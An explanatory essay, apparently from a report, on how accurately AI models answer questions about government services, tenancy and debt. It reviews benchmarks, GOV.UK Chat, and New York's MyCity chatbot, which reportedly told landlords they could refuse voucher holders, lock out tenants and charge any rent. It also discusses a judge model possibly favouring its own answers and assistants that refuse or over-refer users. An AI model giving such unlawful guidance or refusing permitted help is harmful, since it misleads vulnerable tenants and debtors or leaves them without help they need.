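The models almost never abstained. The researchers checked the classifier by hand and found that it mistook 0.67% of proper answers for abstentions. Most of the abstention rates in the table are lower than that, so classifier errors alone could account for them. The researchers did not report how many real abstentions the classifier missed, and it counted an answer with a disclaimer, or with advice to consult an expert, as an ordinary answer. Whether the models should have abstained more often depends on how much harm a wrong answer would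 do.

Models also get no credit in this test for asking the user a question. The Open Data Institute rightly criticises Qwen3 32B for telling a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which the deadline depends on. But each model could reply only once, and a reply that only asked this question would have contained no supported claims. In the SNAP test, assistants did much better once they could have a conversation.

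The institute also says that models became less accurate when researchers forced them to be concise, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers added three sample questions and answers to the prompt rather than limiting the length of answers. Six of the eleven models then made fewer claims. Five of those six scored lower, three of them by only about 0.01, and the sixth, ChatGPT 5.2, scored slightly higher.

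### Can the scores be right?

Long answers should score badly under this formula, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the longest answers and got the highest mean score. For a reference with 10 facts, Claude Haiku's answer would have about 27 claims. If 10 of them matched the facts and the other 17 were true but additional, precision would be 0.38 and the score about 0.55. Its actual mean was 0.87, which requires a precision of at least 0.77. The judge must therefore have counted about 21 of the 27 claims as supported by a list of 10 facts.

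A longer reference would not solve the puzzle. For each supported claim to match a fact of its own, the average reference would need about 57 facts, and the average reference is only 499 characters long, or roughly 80 words. (These sums use averages, so a minority of extremely long answers could account for some of the gap, but hardly for all of it.)

Repetition is one possible explanation. Recall counts supported claims, not the reference facts that an answer covers, so an answer that stated one correct fact in five different ways would get a perfect score against a five-fact reference. Majithia and colleagues say they chose F1@K to stop models gaining from repetition, but their formula doesn't do so. However, their human checkers found that the claims split out of an answer rarely overlapped. If that is right, the more likely explanation is that the judge is too lenient and passes claims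 because they sound plausible or fit with the reference, even when the reference doesn't contain them.

Llama 3.1 8B is a very small model to use as a judge. Majithia and colleagues describe its agreement with human markers as strong but give no figure, whereas Vals AI published the counts for its SNAP judge. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the eleven models tested and came third, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers. The Open Data Institute nevertheless concludes that small, cheap models often do as well as large ones on these questions. That may be true, and would be good news for a charity with little money, but the ranking is weak evidence for it because one of the small models did the marking.

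The reference answers have problems too. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs twice, which helped the researchers improve their instructions to Qwen, but the paper gives no error rate for the finished set. In one of its three printed examples, the invented asker is a girl under 18 who can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund and wants help from HMRC, the tax authority. The reference answer says that the money normally arrives within three weeks "but it can take up to 10 days" if she provides bank details, which makes no sense because ten days is less than three weeks. An assistant that explained the timing properly could lose marks for contradicting the reference answer.

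CitizenQuery-UK therefore gives good evidence that models make some serious mistakes about public services and rarely answer that they don't know. It doesn't show what share of their statements are true, so a mean of 0.87 doesn't imply that 87% are correct.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, avoids the problem of the judge by having the charity's staff mark the answers. Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But the chatbots sometimes gave an old figure or policy as the current one, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. The Sure Start error is of the same kind. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an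 error rate, but asking them daily showed that a chatbot may answer correctly one day and wrongly the next, which a single run can't show.

### What the invented askers could have shown

Majithia and colleagues give no CitizenQuery-UK scores by income or education, so their results don't show whether poorer or less educated people get worse answers. The prompt printed in the paper does give the model the asker's income, education and digital skill, and invites it to adapt its answer. *OpenGovCorpus*, by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, in which a grader that took account of the asker found "context and persona mismatches". The summary doesn't specify which askers the answers failed to fit.

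So the study doesn't show whether an assistant that learns of a user's poverty omits options, explains things more clearly or does neither. The average is consistent with a large gap or with none.

Splitting the existing scores by income would not show whether income itself affects the quality of the answers, because the invented users ask different questions. If those below the poverty line ask more about benefits and those with high incomes ask more about capital gains, a lower score for the poor might result from benefits questions being harder rather than from the user's income. A test that changed only the income would avoid this problem, but a label reading "under poverty limit" is much blunter than anything a real person is likely to type.

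The paper does not break down its scores by topic either, so readers can't tell whether models do worse on housing than on driving licences. One of its stated aims was to find out which topics models get wrong.

### The government's own assistant

The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, has built an assistant called GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, a transparency record from October 2025, describes the system. It splits about 100,000 pages of guidance into some 700,000 passages and searches for the passages closest in meaning to the user's question. A Claude model writes an answer from these passages, and a language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and any hint of advice. The user sees the answer with links to the pages behind it.

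Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat in two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people used it in the GOV.UK phone app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy, up from 76% in the earliest tests, and attributes the rise to the work of the service's data scientists and to better underlying models.

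This is a stricter measure than F1@K, because assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of the question. GOV.UK Chat also leaves more questions unanswered than the models in CitizenQuery-UK did. It answers 88% of the questions within its scope, even after the team taught it to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. If the 90% applies only to questions that got an answer, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate one. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) argues that a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one.

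The service says that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than popular consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no figures for them. It had not published its test questions when it wrote the transparency record. It gives only an overall accuracy figure, with no breakdown by topic or by users' income or education. The app pilot recruited through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps, so everyone in it had an Apple device and was probably comfortable with new software. The service reports that 73% of app users (33 people) found the tool useful and 64% (29 people) were satisfied, but it analysed only 45 survey responses.

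An outside check was less favourable. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns for better treatment of people who can't afford tax advice, tried the assistant on common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant correctly told someone with £5,000 of bank interest that this amount was too low to require a tax return, though other circumstances might. But the assistant wrongly said that there would be no capital gains tax on giving a house to a sister. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large bill.

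LITRG also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to return the winter fuel payment, which helps with heating costs. The assistant began with a confident no. People have to repay the money if their total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so the answer is right only for someone with no more than £2,000 of other taxable income. The assistant then suggested checking the threshold, but LITRG worries that people will stop at the first line. It would have been better to ask whether the person had any other income. LITRG's test was small and covered only tax, so its impression that accuracy was below 90% doesn't refute the official figure. But the test does show that a model restricted to official guidance can still misapply it.

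GOV.UK Chat's safeguards may also make it harder for people with urgent letters to get help. According to the transparency record, the system rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number. A claimant who pasted in a whole benefits letter, including the office's phone number, would presumably be refused until they removed the number. Because GOV.UK Chat does not give advice, it can explain how to challenge a decision but is not meant to say whether a particular person should.

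The government added GOV.UK Chat to the app without publicity on March 26, 2026 and launched it officially on May 14. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, so fewer than 2% had tried the assistant. In August, Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it experimental and said the team was working first on helping people ask an opening question, especially those with little or no experience of AI.

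Users need a smartphone and a government login. The service planned to start testing ways to offer the assistant on the GOV.UK website later in 2026. Until the assistant is available there, people without a smartphone have to search the guidance themselves.

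## Tenancy disputes

A tenant who asks an assistant about a notice to leave needs to know whether it is valid, as well as what it demands, because a landlord may send a notice that breaks the rules, by mistake or on purpose. A landlord who wants a tenant to leave has no duty comparable to a benefits office's duty to pay people what the rules allow.

### Forty-one days' notice by text

*AI & tenancy advice* (Ross, 2026) describes a test in which the Tenants' Union of New South Wales, Australia, put one question to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot without signing in. The union wrote as an imaginary tenant in the state whose landlord wanted to move back into the home and had given 41 days' notice by text message. The tenant asked when to move out.

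The tenant doesn't have to leave on that date. A landlord in New South Wales can end a tenancy to move back in, but must give 60 days' notice if the tenant's current fixed term is six months or less, and 90 days' notice otherwise. The notice must come with a tenant information statement and a statement of evidence from the owner. It normally can't be sent by text message unless the tenant has agreed to that. Even after a valid notice, the tenant can stay until the state's Civil and Administrative Tribunal orders them to go.

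| What a correct answer includes | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statements that must come with the notice | Missed both | Nearly right, but wrongly required a statutory declaration | Missed the tenant information statement |
| A text message isn't usually valid notice | Right | Right | Right |
| The notice period is 60 or 90 days | Gave only 90 | Right | Gave only 90 |
| The tenant can stay until the tribunal makes an order | Missed | Right | Right, and the most precise |
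| Reliable sources | Mostly, but also an estate agent's site | Mostly, but also an estate agent's site | Yes |

Ross judged all three answers broadly right, but with mistakes that the union would train its own advocates to avoid.

The mistake about 90 days makes no difference to this tenant yet, because 41 days is too short under either rule. It would matter if, for example, the tenant had a six-month fixed term and the landlord now sent a valid notice of 65 days. A tenant who had relied on ChatGPT or Copilot would think the notice 25 days too short and might ignore it. Gemini's mistake could also lead the tenant to reject a valid notice because the owner's evidence wasn't a statutory declaration (a formal statement that it is an offence to falsify). The omissions in ChatGPT's and Copilot's answers could instead lead the tenant to accept an invalid notice, since someone who doesn't know that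 a notice needs an information statement won't spot that it is missing.

The answers also differed on what the tenant should do next. ChatGPT's advice was based on the tenant challenging the notice at the tribunal, which Ross describes as possible but rarely the next step. A tenant who followed that advice would start a case that the landlord would otherwise have to bring.

All three assistants offered to draft a reply to the landlord. Ross warns that mistakes can compound here, because a tenant who sends the letter has acted on them. The tribunal allows people to use AI to draft and summarise, but not to prepare witness statements or other evidence. Anyone who submits an AI-drafted argument must personally check every reference in it.

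Asking each assistant one question once can't show which of the three is best, especially as Full Fact found that a chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next. The question was also easier than many real ones because it named the state. Ross warns that assistants may mix up tenancy law from different places, and a worried tenant may not think to say where they live.

### Who takes disputes to a chatbot

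JUSTICE, a British law-reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. Seventy-seven shared their conversations with the researchers.

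Tenancy deposits, evictions and rent disputes featured prominently in these conversations, alongside faulty goods and unfair dismissals. JUSTICE gives no separate figure for housing, so the rate of about one in six covers legal disputes in general. That rate is probably too high for Britain as a whole because the researchers also recruited through Prolific, although they matched their sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity.

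The chatbot users were younger than the other people with disputes, and more likely to be male and in work. Among 18- to 24-year-olds with a dispute, 26% had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Most chatbot users seem to look for help wherever they can find it. They used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and only 6% relied on AI alone. They were somewhat more likely than non-users to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline, but less likely to have seen a solicitor (33.9%, against 44.6%). The chatbot might have taken the solicitor's place, but age could also explain some of the difference, since a 22-year-old arguing over a deposit is unlikely to hire a solicitor anyway.

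JUSTICE suggests that chatbots may be widening the justice gap for women, older people and the unemployed, who use them less. That follows only if the chatbots' help is useful, which the study can't show because it did not grade the replies and leaves their quality to future research.

### Eviction law, state by state

Researchers need an answer key to mark legal answers in large numbers. For American evictions, they can use a database belonging to the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid. Legally trained researchers and students searched each state's housing law to answer the same list of questions. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, turned the database into Housing Statute QA, a test of 6,853 yes/no questions with the statutes that support each answer.

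Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, count 226 rules in a test of eviction law that covers 46 states, Washington, DC and Puerto Rico. One rule covers whether the law requires a corporate landlord to have an attorney. The answer varies by jurisdiction for 183 of the rules, so a model that has learned only what is typical of American eviction law will get many of them wrong.

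Zheng and colleagues tested two small models. GPT-4o-mini, from OpenAI, answered 48.2% of the questions correctly from memory, which is no better than tossing a coin. Its accuracy rose to 71.7% when a search program first found a passage of state law for it, and to 78.0% when the researchers gave it the right statute. Llama 3 8B, from Meta, went from 58.8% with no statute to 75.3% with the right one.

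Search gave GPT-4o-mini about four-fifths of the gain that the right statute could bring. The search was somewhat easier because it covered only the correct state's statutes, but the best method still put a relevant statute among its first ten results only 69% of the time.

GPT-4o-mini got 22% of the questions wrong even when it was given the right statute. Some of these errors may come from the test itself. Zheng and colleagues split each multiple-choice question in the database into yes/no questions, one for each option, and a statute that supports the original answer doesn't always settle every option.

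These scores are out of date, since both models date from 2024 and were small even then. Rerunning the test on current assistants wouldn't measure them fairly either, because the answer key records the law as it stood on January 1, 2021. An assistant would lose marks for applying a 2024 rule it had found on the web. The finding most likely to last is the size of the gap between answering from memory and answering with the statute.

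Later work suggests that small models are still poor at distinguishing between different states' rules. Heimann and Jacob take one rule and a pair of states, and check whether the model leans more towards "yes" for the state where "yes" is correct. A general leaning towards "yes" or "no" can't distort this measure. A model that couldn't distinguish between the states would pass half of the checks, for a score of 0.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, scored 0.56 on one group of states and 0.54 on the rest.

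Heimann and Jacob then trained the model on 1,176 facts about the first group. Ordinary training raised its score on that group only to 0.65. They attribute this to the training examples, in which long legal citations made up 81% of the text and the yes/no answers only 5%, so the model mostly learned citations. A method that gave more weight to the answers reached 0.77. But the score for the states left out of the training rose only to 0.60, so learning some states' eviction law taught the model little about the others'. These results don't show how well a leading assistant with web search would do. They matter more to a charity that hopes to run a small, cheap model of its own.

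Such a charity would need to add search, as *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) found for the tenancy act in Ontario, Canada. An older small model couldn't cite the act unaided. With both training and search, it cited exactly the right section and subsection 48% of the time and never invented one. The test set was small, and people had not yet verified it.

Search can do much better than that. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes a system built around the way statutes are organised. It answered questions about unemployment law in all 50 states with 83% accuracy. When the researchers checked its apparent mistakes against the law, they found that many were correct answers, because the government's answer key had left out valid provisions. Correcting for this raised the accuracy to 92%. The eviction database was also compiled by hand, so it could have similar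 gaps.

The questions in Housing Statute QA also differ from a tenant's real question because they average about 15 tokens and ask about a single rule. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks give models problems that a lawyer has already tidied up. People without lawyers bury the important fact in a long story, leave it out, or start from a mistaken idea of the law. About three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer.

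Lou and Shin illustrate the point by testing three small, old OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. They added typing errors to the questions or surrounded them with irrelevant descriptions of beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. The experiment is weak evidence about tenants, because they seldom misspell every fourth word or include descriptions of scenery in their questions. Lou and Shin present it only as a starting point, and their argument about tidy questions doesn't depend on it. They also predict that better models will widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without, because only a lawyer can supply the facts in good order. That seems less certain, since conversation helped in the SNAP test and a good assistant could ask a tenant for the missing date.

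### What makes an answer useful

An answer can be right about the law and still leave a tenant worse off. In many US states, a tenant can withhold rent if the landlord fails to make repairs. But the landlord may respond by filing for eviction, and tenants who have missed a procedural step often lose. Hagan argues in *Measuring What Matters* that an answer about withholding rent should mention this risk and direct the tenant to a local tenants' organisation.

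Hagan runs Stanford University's Legal Design Lab, which has spent several years working out what a good answer to a legal question contains. For *Measuring What Matters*, 46 members of the public tried AI tools for legal help and 21 legal professionals ranked different qualities by importance. The lab began with 22 criteria, and its *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* now defines 24.

| Group | What the lab looks for |
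|---|---|
| Presentation | Plain language, a clear layout, empathy, nothing offensive, encouragement to act |
| Coverage | The law of the user's own area, practical steps, an explanation of rights and duties, contact details for services, forms and tools, legal citations, questions about missing facts |
| Quality of content | Thoroughness, a grasp of the person's situation, no vague generalities, no errors about procedure, law or paperwork |
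| Sources | Legal experts, non-profit or government bodies, local organisations |
| Informed use | Advice to consult a lawyer, a warning that the answer may contain mistakes |
| Equity | The same detail and options whoever asks |

The people in Hagan's research cared most about whether an answer gave clear steps to follow. Both the public and the professionals ranked legal citations low, whereas the Tenants' Union made good sources one of its five tests. Most tenants won't read a statute, so the low ranking makes sense. But citations are still useful, because a tenant who quotes the right section to a landlord is harder to dismiss, and an adviser can check a cited answer much faster.

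Hagan found that the most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as a wrong deadline, court or legal step. This fits awkwardly with another of her conclusions, that a slightly imprecise answer with clear steps can be worth more than an accurate one without them. Her example of a useful answer tells a tenant to respond within a short time, "often 7 days", and adds that the period may differ. If the tenant actually has five days, the clear step could lead straight to a missed deadline. An assistant could avoid the problem by asking where the tenant lives and when the notice arrived, or by telling the tenant to call the court that day. (Hagan also found that too many warnings can stop people from acting at all.)

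*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing public legal tools on whether they prevent foreseeable mistakes, such as missing a deadline, filing in the wrong place or relying on another area's law. Housing Statute QA tests whether a model correctly answers questions about a state's rules, but not whether a tenant who read the answer would file the right form in time.

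People who deal with tenants every day are well placed to judge AI answers about tenancy. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Interviewing Legal Experts on the Quality of AI Answers* describes showing legal aid attorneys, court help staff and hotline operators two AI answers to the same landlord-and-tenant question. The experts choose the better answer and explain why aloud. Annotators make the same kind of choice when developers train an assistant, but these experts have seen what happens to tenants who follow bad advice. The lab planned to publish a comparison of models based on the sessions. Four lawyers also reviewed chatbot conversations for *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), but the only housing specialist among them worked on foreclosures, which concern homeowners.

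A case at the University of Sussex's housing clinic illustrates why legal accuracy isn't enough. *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026) describes a client who arrived with nine legal claims about a dispute dating back to 2022, including late protection of a deposit, missing safety certificates, removed furniture and noise. Bouzekrai, a law student, could see AI's influence in how the client had set them out. The problems were real and the case was logically organised, but some of the advice was incomplete or subtly wrong, and only the deposit claim was feasible.

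Bouzekrai fairly concludes that the client needed someone to judge what the law could do for her, which the AI had not done. But the file may also have contained useful information. Landlords have 30 days to protect a deposit, and a tenant who had never heard of that rule wouldn't know she had a claim. Bouzekrai doesn't explain which claims came from the chatbot or why eight of them failed, so it is unclear how much the AI helped or harmed her. The client was also lucky to get a last-minute appointment. Bouzekrai cites Law Society data that 44% of the UK has no local housing advice provider, and a tenant without one might have taken all nine claims to court.

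### New York's MyCity chatbot

Landlords use AI tools too, and New York City built one partly for them. In late 2023 the city launched a chatbot on MyCity, its website for public services, to help business owners understand local rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform.

About five months later, the news organisation The Markup reported on its tests of the bot. The article, which HackerNoon republished as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, describes questions a landlord might ask, such as whether buildings have to accept Section 8 vouchers, which pay part of the rent for low-income tenants. The bot answered that landlords did not have to take these tenants. But the city has banned discrimination based on a tenant's lawful source of income since 2008, with some exceptions, as Quartz found on the city's website.

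The bot made other serious errors about housing. DailyAI reports that, according to the bot's answers to Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent.

These answers posed the greatest risk to people who weren't using the bot. A landlord who believed the bot might turn away a family with a voucher, and the family would have no way to know why. Studies that compare the answers given to rich and poor users can't detect this harm, because the poor person never asks the bot a question.

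Like GOV.UK Chat, the bot was meant to rely on official information. This information came from the city's Department of Small Business Services, according to Futurism's *Fight City Hall*. Rules that protect tenants may not be prominent in material written for businesses, which could be why the bot missed a rule that the city had published elsewhere.

The city didn't take the bot down. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that it was still on the official website days after the first story, and The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) found that it was still encouraging illegal behaviour. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, defended the bot and promised it would improve. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* later concluded that the bot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent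 information.

In January 2026, 22 months after reporters first published the bot's mistakes, the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close it. According to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business chatbot*, he did so at a press conference about a $12 billion gap in the city's budget. Mamdani put the bot's cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. The bot's old page now has a notice that the test has ended.

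The bot's answers date from 2024, so they don't show what a current assistant would tell a landlord about vouchers. Landlords can now ask the same assistants as their tenants, and giving landlords better answers could help both sides. If the landlord in New South Wales had asked a good assistant before sending the text, the tenant would probably have received a proper notice with at least 60 days to find another home. But the tenant would also have lost the chance to use the faulty notice to stay longer.

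## Debt, and how cautious an assistant should be

A tenant in New South Wales who ignores a faulty notice can stay until the tribunal makes an order, but someone in the United States who ignores a debt lawsuit usually loses. The court can enter a default judgment, which means the creditor wins because the defendant never replied. Most American debt suits end this way, although defendants could have won many of them, according to *You Can Win That Debt Collection Lawsuit*, a guide from Upsolve, a non-profit that helps people get out of debt.

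Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the country. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an audit of 188 cases there won by default by debt buyers, companies that buy old debts cheaply and sue to collect them. The researchers estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand mistaken default judgments in debt cases each year. They have built an AI tool that helps reviewers find gaps in the creditor's paperwork, which could protect defendants who never ask anyone for help.

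### What a good answer contains

Suppose a debt buyer sues a warehouse worker for $3,000 on an old credit card, and she asks an assistant what to do. The assistant should first tell her the deadline to respond, which depends on where she lives. In California she has 30 days, according to California Courts' *Respond to a debt lawsuit*. In Washington State she has 20 days from the day someone hands her the papers, according to the legal aid site WashingtonLawHelp.

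This deadline is easy to confuse with another one. Upsolve's *I Am Being Sued for a Credit Card Debt. Now What?* explains that US debt collectors also have to give people 30 days to dispute a debt. But a letter to the collector does not count as a reply to the court. An assistant that confused the two periods could tell the worker in Washington that they have ten more days to reply than they really do.

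She also needs to know how to reply. In California she fills in a form called an Answer, has a copy formally delivered to the creditor's lawyer and files the original with the court. Filing costs between $225 and $450, so an assistant that doesn't mention the fee waiver may discourage her from replying. If the 30 days have passed, she should ask the court whether the creditor has obtained a default, because she can still file if it hasn't.

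Her reply has to include a legal reason why she doesn't owe the money, and losing her job isn't one. She might argue that the creditor waited too long to sue or failed to credit payments she made. If a debt buyer is suing her, she can also demand proof of the debt and of who owns it, as The Bankruptcy Site's *How to Handle a Debt Collection Lawsuit* recommends. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, says collectors covered by federal debt collection law can't sue once the time limit has expired. Some may sue anyway, and she generally has to raise the expired time limit herself.

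WashingtonLawHelp advises people sued for a debt to admit the statements that are true, deny those that are false, and deny for lack of information those they can't judge. She may know that she had the card but not whether this company owns the debt or has added it up correctly. This advice is better than that of a commercial guide, *7 Ways To Defend a Debt Collection Lawsuit*, which recommends not admitting liability and making the creditor prove the debt. An assistant that told her to deny everything could lead her to sign a false statement.

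She shouldn't send the collector a small goodwill payment before checking how old the debt is. In some states, a payment on an old debt restarts the time limit for suing, which could take away her best defence. Even if she pays, she still needs to reply to the court.

An assistant's answer about debt should name a source of help that is really free, such as legal aid or the court's self-help service. In an August 2026 interview with the TV station WTVR, the adviser Nitzsche worried that for-profit debt settlement companies would pay to rank on ChatGPT, as they have on Google.

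### Little evidence about debt

There appears to be no published test that grades assistants' answers to questions about debt lawsuits, and very little graded evidence on debt of any kind. The British consumer group Which? put 15 money questions to five free AI tools in 2026. A question asking for tips on paying off debt had one of the three highest combined scores, but Which? didn't publish the score for that question. General tips are also much easier to find online than the right response to a court summons.

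The Australian consumer group CHOICE asked about hardship more directly in *Can you rely on AI for money advice?* (2024), but didn't grade the answers. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI what to do about unaffordable rent or mortgage payments, and whether payday loans and "buy now, pay later" were good ideas. ChatGPT and Meta AI directed an imaginary Australian with mortgage trouble to American services. ChatGPT listed the pros and cons of payday loans, while the other two warned against them.

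CHOICE showed the conversations to Ally Stuart, a financial counsellor on Australia's National Debt Helpline, who called the balanced presentation "fundamentally dangerous" for desperate people. Another counsellor, Arthur Lee, said that someone who wants a payday loan to buy food may need emergency food relief instead. The models in those conversations are more than two years old, so their mistakes are poor evidence about current ones. The counsellors' criticism is still useful, because an accurate, balanced answer can be careless.

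Recent British work on debt has mostly concerned how people and advisers might use AI. In 2025 the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, published research on how consumers use AI for debt and financial advice. In April 2026 the Money Advice Liaison Group and the AI firm Wyser published a study funded by the government-backed Money and Pensions Service. According to Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026), they concluded that debt advice from AI without an adviser needs robust safeguards. Neither study fills the gap in evidence about accuracy.

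### When is an answer better than none?

An assistant is too cautious if it refuses to help the worker or only sends her to a lawyer she can't afford, and not cautious enough if it confidently and wrongly tells her that the debt is too old to sue on. A more cautious assistant will usually give fewer wrong answers but also withhold some right ones, so the right amount of caution depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

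In an invented example, a right answer saves the user $1,000 compared with no answer, and a wrong one costs her $500. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected value in dollars is 1,000*p* − 500(1 − *p*), or 1,500*p* − 500. This is positive when *p* is more than one third, so an assistant that is wrong more often than right could still leave her better off, on average, than one that doesn't answer.

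Now suppose she can see a free adviser whose help is worth $600 to her, and that she will rely on either the adviser or the assistant, but not both. The assistant should answer only if 1,500*p* − 500 is more than 600, which requires a *p* above 73%. More generally, if a right answer gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L* and the alternative is worth *A*, the assistant should answer when

*p* > (*L* + *A*) / (*G* + *L*)

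The table keeps the gain from a right answer at $1,000 and changes the rest.

| Her situation | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of the alternative | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | $500 | $0 | 33% |
| A free adviser at hand | $500 | $600 | 73% |
| A 50% chance of getting through to that adviser | $500 | $300 | 53% |
| No adviser, and a wrong answer loses her the whole $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 | 75% |
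| No adviser, and she would have lost by default anyway | $100 | $0 | 9% |

The harm from a wrong answer depends largely on what she would have done without the assistant. If she would have filed a reply on her own, a wrong deadline from the assistant could make her lose the case. But most defendants in Los Angeles do nothing, and if she would have done the same, a wrong answer probably leaves her little worse off.

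How cautious an assistant should be also depends on whether the person can reach an adviser. In Britain, National Debtline gives free advice by phone and webchat. Together with its sister service for businesses, it helped more than 216,800 people in 2025, according to Credit Connect's *Debt charity helped more than 216,000 tackle £2.9bn of debt last year* (2026). An assistant with a 60% chance of being right should refer someone who can get through to such a service, but answer someone who has no adviser. Even in Britain, a referral may lead to a long wait, because the Money Advice Liaison Group's chief executive describes a debt advice sector with rising demand and widespread budget deficits.

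The calculation assumes that the assistant knows how likely it is to be right. That is a big assumption, given how rarely models declined to answer the questions about British government services. A standard disclaimer on every answer doesn't help the worker tell which answers to doubt.

An assistant can also answer part of her question. It might be 95% sure of the deadline but only 50% sure whether the debt is too old. In that case it can give her the deadline and the form, ask when she last made a payment, and suggest that she take the harder question to legal aid. It can ask whether she has anyone to turn to. That is safer than guessing from the way she writes, which might lead it to refuse some kinds of people more often than others.

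### What lawyers want assistants to do

For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues held workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, 12 of them practising attorneys, on how a chatbot should respond to legal questions from the public. They collected 33 cases from Reddit's legal advice forum, case law and case studies. Each expert saw 20 cases and chose two to four of them, then either picked from seven kinds of response or wrote a new one. The seven ranged from giving only a content warning or refusing, through providing legal information and helping the person work through the question, to recommending an action.

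The experts most often preferred legal information without an opinion. None chose the content warning, and few chose to recommend an action. Experts who used AI more were more open to detailed answers tailored to the user.

The experts said that information becomes opinion when someone applies the law to a particular person's facts. They thought an assistant could tell the warehouse worker that creditors have a limited time to sue, but not that her creditor has missed the deadline. They also suggested that it should not recommend steps, predict who will win or weigh the risks of an action against its benefits. An assistant that followed this advice literally would be more cautious than the California courts, which tell every defendant who decides to respond to fill in an Answer and file it within 30 days.

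Many of the experts liked the idea of a chatbot that asks follow-up questions, as a lawyer does in a first call with a client. This would help the worker find out which facts matter. But one expert warned that narrowing down facts and rules in this way means "you're starting to make the AI become your lawyer". The experts also warned that her opponent could obtain what she tells a chatbot, although what she tells a lawyer is normally protected. A casual message admitting that she owes the money might undo a carefully worded Answer.

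The experts also wanted an assistant to consider the user's income, location and time, since advice that requires a lawyer may be useless to someone who can't hire one. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule against recommending steps. Cheong and colleagues recruited the experts through mailing lists and personal networks, and asked them what a 2023 chatbot should do. The experts' preferences are good evidence of what worries lawyers, but they don't show which kind of answer leaves people better off.

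A small test by Georgia Appleseed, a legal non-profit in the US state of Georgia, looked at chatbots' actual answers, though about school discipline rather than debt. It followed a case described in the group's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using*. A mother asked ChatGPT for help after her young son was suspended for fighting. ChatGPT drafted a letter threatening legal action, based on the assumption that a few signs of ADHD meant the school should have tested him for a disability. Instead of sending it, she called Georgia Appleseed, and her son was back at school the following week.

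For the pilot, Georgia Appleseed asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four detailed questions each. In a blind review, an attorney, an advocate and an AI model scored the 12 answers on legal accuracy, practical usefulness, plain language, referrals to a lawyer, caveats and the risk of harm. Claude averaged 31.27 out of 40 points, Gemini 28.79 and ChatGPT 26.81.

Individual raters flagged five of the 12 answers as potentially harmful, meaning that a parent who followed the advice could miss a deadline, give up a right or weaken her position. Three of these came from ChatGPT and one each from Claude and Gemini. All three chatbots scored 4.42 out of 5 for plain language, so a parent would have found the harmful answers easy to read. The attorney most often criticized answers for not telling the parent to seek legal help.

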